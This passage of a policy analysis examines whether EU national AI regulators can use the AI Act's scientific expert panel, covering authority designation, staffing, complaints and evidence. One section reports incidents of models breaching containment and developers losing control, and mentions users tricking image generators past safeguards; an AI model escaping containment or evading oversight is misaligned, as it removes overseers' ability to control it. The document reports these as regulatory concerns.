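Some of this has probably changed. *Single Point of Contact*, a page from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), describes the country's contact point for AI as if it were already working. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a September count of 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU and the three EEA-EFTA countries. But its database lists central authorities for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had appointed none as of June. Either all three acted over the summer or the database includes bodies that governments are only expected to appoint, so the June count seems the safer guide. The European Commission's *AI Board holds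 its tenth meeting* (2026) shows that member states were still reporting to each other on appointing these authorities on 18 November, so the work was not over by then.

In recital 2 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's legislators partly blame delays in setting up national governance for making compliance more burdensome than expected. Recital 40 gives the delay in establishing authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. During the negotiations, Germany suggested a later deadline for setting up national supervision, or a standstill before the Commission could start infringement proceedings against late countries. Ireland had already named its own authorities but wanted the other member states to consider Germany's suggestion, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

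A country without an authority still has the right to call on the experts, because Article 69 gives that right to member states. But only market surveillance authorities can use the detailed procedure for requests, and only they can run the investigation in which the advice would be useful. The right therefore probably had little practical value for the six countries with no authority in June.

It is hard to tell whether Denmark meets this first condition. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark as having named its authorities, because a law in force since August 2025 designated the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the Court Administration. Yet in August 2026, just after the transparency rules began to apply, the responsible ministry said it was still working on naming supervisors. The previous government's bill on supervision had lapsed with the March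 election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the coming parliamentary year. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covers only the rules that applied then, such as the prohibitions. In that case, a Danish authority could ask the panel for help with a banned system but not with an unlabelled deepfake.

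### Staff and money

A legally established authority may still have no staff who can examine a model. Article 70 of the Act therefore requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. An authority that fully met this standard would need the panel only for unusual cases.

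Governments had to report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff by 2 August 2025, and must do so again every two years. The first reports can't have been very informative, since most countries had not finished choosing their authorities by then. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the requirements for hiring tools and credit scoring begin, so governments will have little time to recruit if the reports show serious shortages. The Commission must pass the reports to the AI Board for discussion, but Article 70 doesn't require it to publish them.

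Several outside observers doubt that national authorities have the resources. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists capacity constraints alongside fragmentation and missed deadlines. Marcelin cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because the Act leaves so much to national bodies. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in the rules. Some experts would rather move the work to the EU level, and Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a call for a new agency. When enforcement started in August, the European Commission itself said it would depend on member states properly naming and resourcing their authorities.

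These are mostly judgements about the whole system, and they don't show that any particular authority is too weak to use the panel. The postponement also helps, because from December 2026 authorities have a year to prepare for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 20 months for AI in regulated products. But a government can't hire for an authority it hasn't yet created, so the extra time helps most where the legal work is already done. It doesn't help with the prohibitions and transparency rules, which authorities have to enforce now.

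### Finding a case and asking a technical question

Authorities will probably learn of most suspect systems through complaints, so people need to know where to complain. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the news agency Ritzau that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool, but it is for AI systems that the office supervises.

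Bodies that protect fundamental rights could fill part of the gap. All 27 member states have identified theirs, and Belgium, Germany and Spain have each identified 20. They include data protection authorities and ombudsmen, which already receive complaints about employers and public offices. According to recital 36 of the Omnibus, these bodies should request information and documents under the AI Act from the competent market surveillance authority. In June, Belgium had no such authority to receive requests from its 20 bodies. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to demand information, so they could still investigate to some extent.

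Once it has a case, the authority must work out what to ask, which itself takes some expertise. The Commission appoints experts only after the AI Office has decided on the request, so they can't help to write it.

Legislators created the access right to reinforce national capacity, so they presumably didn't mean it only for authorities that already have specialists. An authority also doesn't need a very sophisticated question. In the call-centre example, the staff only had to notice that they couldn't separate tone from vocabulary, which a careful investigator could do without knowing how to train a speech model. Lack of expertise is a more serious problem when the authority doesn't suspect anything. Someone who has never seen a hiring tool learn a proxy for ethnicity, such as a postcode, may accept the firm's assurance that the tool doesn't use ethnic data.

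Experience with a sector can partly make up for a lack of AI specialists. Cabas Arráiz found that about two-thirds of the 30 countries spread enforcement across existing regulators. Ireland's 15 authorities include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the media regulator, according to CADE's *EU AI Act enforcement gears up with 15 authorities named in Ireland*. A central bank already knows how lenders judge borrowers and how to spot a suspicious pattern of refusals. It is also used to demanding data from reluctant firms.

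The disadvantage is that 15 bodies are unlikely to each have an AI specialist. A single agency like Spain's can concentrate its specialists, though it will know less about medicine or banking than the regulators in those fields. Ireland's plan for a National AI Office to coordinate its regulators might combine the advantages of both. If that office employs a few technical staff, they could help a small regulator draft its request and notice when two regulators are about to ask the panel the same thing.

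### Getting the request accepted

The AI Office must then decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it is short of staff itself. The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks have since urged the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, according to a short item on a Czech website (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). By October, the Commission was also facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

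The figure of 36 covers only part of the AI Office. The panel's secretariat handles requests for the experts, and a handful of national requests a year shouldn't overwhelm it. But it may need the evaluation unit's specialists to judge whether a technical question justifies three experts' time. Recital 29 of the Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This is subject to the EU's budget procedure, so the recital doesn't guarantee any new posts.

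The Omnibus relieved national authorities of some of their hardest cases by moving responsibility for some systems to the AI Office. A small country no longer has to investigate a frontier laboratory's main product. But the panel's experts now have to divide their limited time between those cases and national requests, so a labour inspectorate with a good question about a CV-sorting tool might have to wait because of an incident at a laboratory in California.

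### Whether the panel has the right experts

The panel's work so far has followed the AI Office's priorities. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The experts also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. After the meeting, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

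At the regular meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on where it needed scientific input. The experts then discussed the scope of their initial work on five subjects, according to the European Commission:

- model evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

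Only the third clearly overlaps with national work, because the Act bans some manipulative AI systems regardless of who makes them. The Commission's account of the meeting describes the panel as helping to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI, and does not mention national authorities.

This agenda is only weak evidence that the panel would neglect a national request. The panel is six months old, several serious incidents happened in its first months, and the high-risk rules that will produce most national cases don't apply yet. Members can also propose topics for future work. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the member states' representatives about the panel at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, so governments at least have a contact.

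The experts' skills matter more than their current agenda. The Commission's list of their fields is almost entirely about general-purpose models, but some of those skills suit national cases well:

| National case | What the authority needs to know | Closest field on the Commission's list | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image generator that users can trick into making illegal images | How easily its filters fail, and what better filters exist | Technical risk mitigations; misuse risks | Good |
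| The call-centre tool | Whether tone of voice changes the score | Capability evaluation | Fair, with a speech specialist |
| A hiring tool that may discriminate | Whether it treats similar candidates differently | Risk assessment methods | Fair, with a statistician |
| AI in a surgical robot | Whether failures could injure patients | None | Poor without medical expertise |

The new ban on intimate-image generators may be national authorities' best early opportunity to use the panel. Several panel members routinely test whether determined users can get around a model's safeguards, and few consumer protection agencies have probably done this before.

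The list of fields also understates the range of people on the panel. Raja Chatila is a roboticist, Maarten de Rijke works on search and recommendation systems, and Michèle Finck is a law professor who has written on data protection. A national authority needs only three suitable experts out of the 60. But the panel may have only one or two for a given subject, and they might be busy or have a conflict of interest. For AI in medical devices, an authority would probably do better to start with its own medicines regulator and ask the panel only about the model.

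### Using the advice in a decision

Even with good advice from the panel, the authority still has to issue an order it can defend. Under the EU's market surveillance regulation, it must state the exact grounds for the order and normally give the firm at least ten working days to respond. A firm with a valuable product will probably hire its own experts to challenge the test, and they might argue that the actors' voices were unrealistic or that the authority tested an old version of the software.

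If a government has announced a supervisor but parliament hasn't yet passed the law empowering it, a firm could challenge the supervisor's legal authority to act, however strong the technical evidence. Countries that relied on existing regulators have an advantage here, at least once they have extended those regulators' powers to the AI Act. Financial supervisors and data protection authorities regularly defend decisions against well-funded companies. A new AI agency would have to learn how to do this, perhaps in its first major case.

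The panel members' reputation might help persuade a judge, but an authority still needs staff who understand the analysis. Article 14 of the implementing regulation does not appear to oblige the experts to testify in a national court, and the case could easily outlast their two-year terms. An authority would therefore be wise to have at least one of its own employees work alongside the experts, repeat the main test and keep the data. If no employee can do this, it may be better off hiring a specialist before asking for the panel's help.
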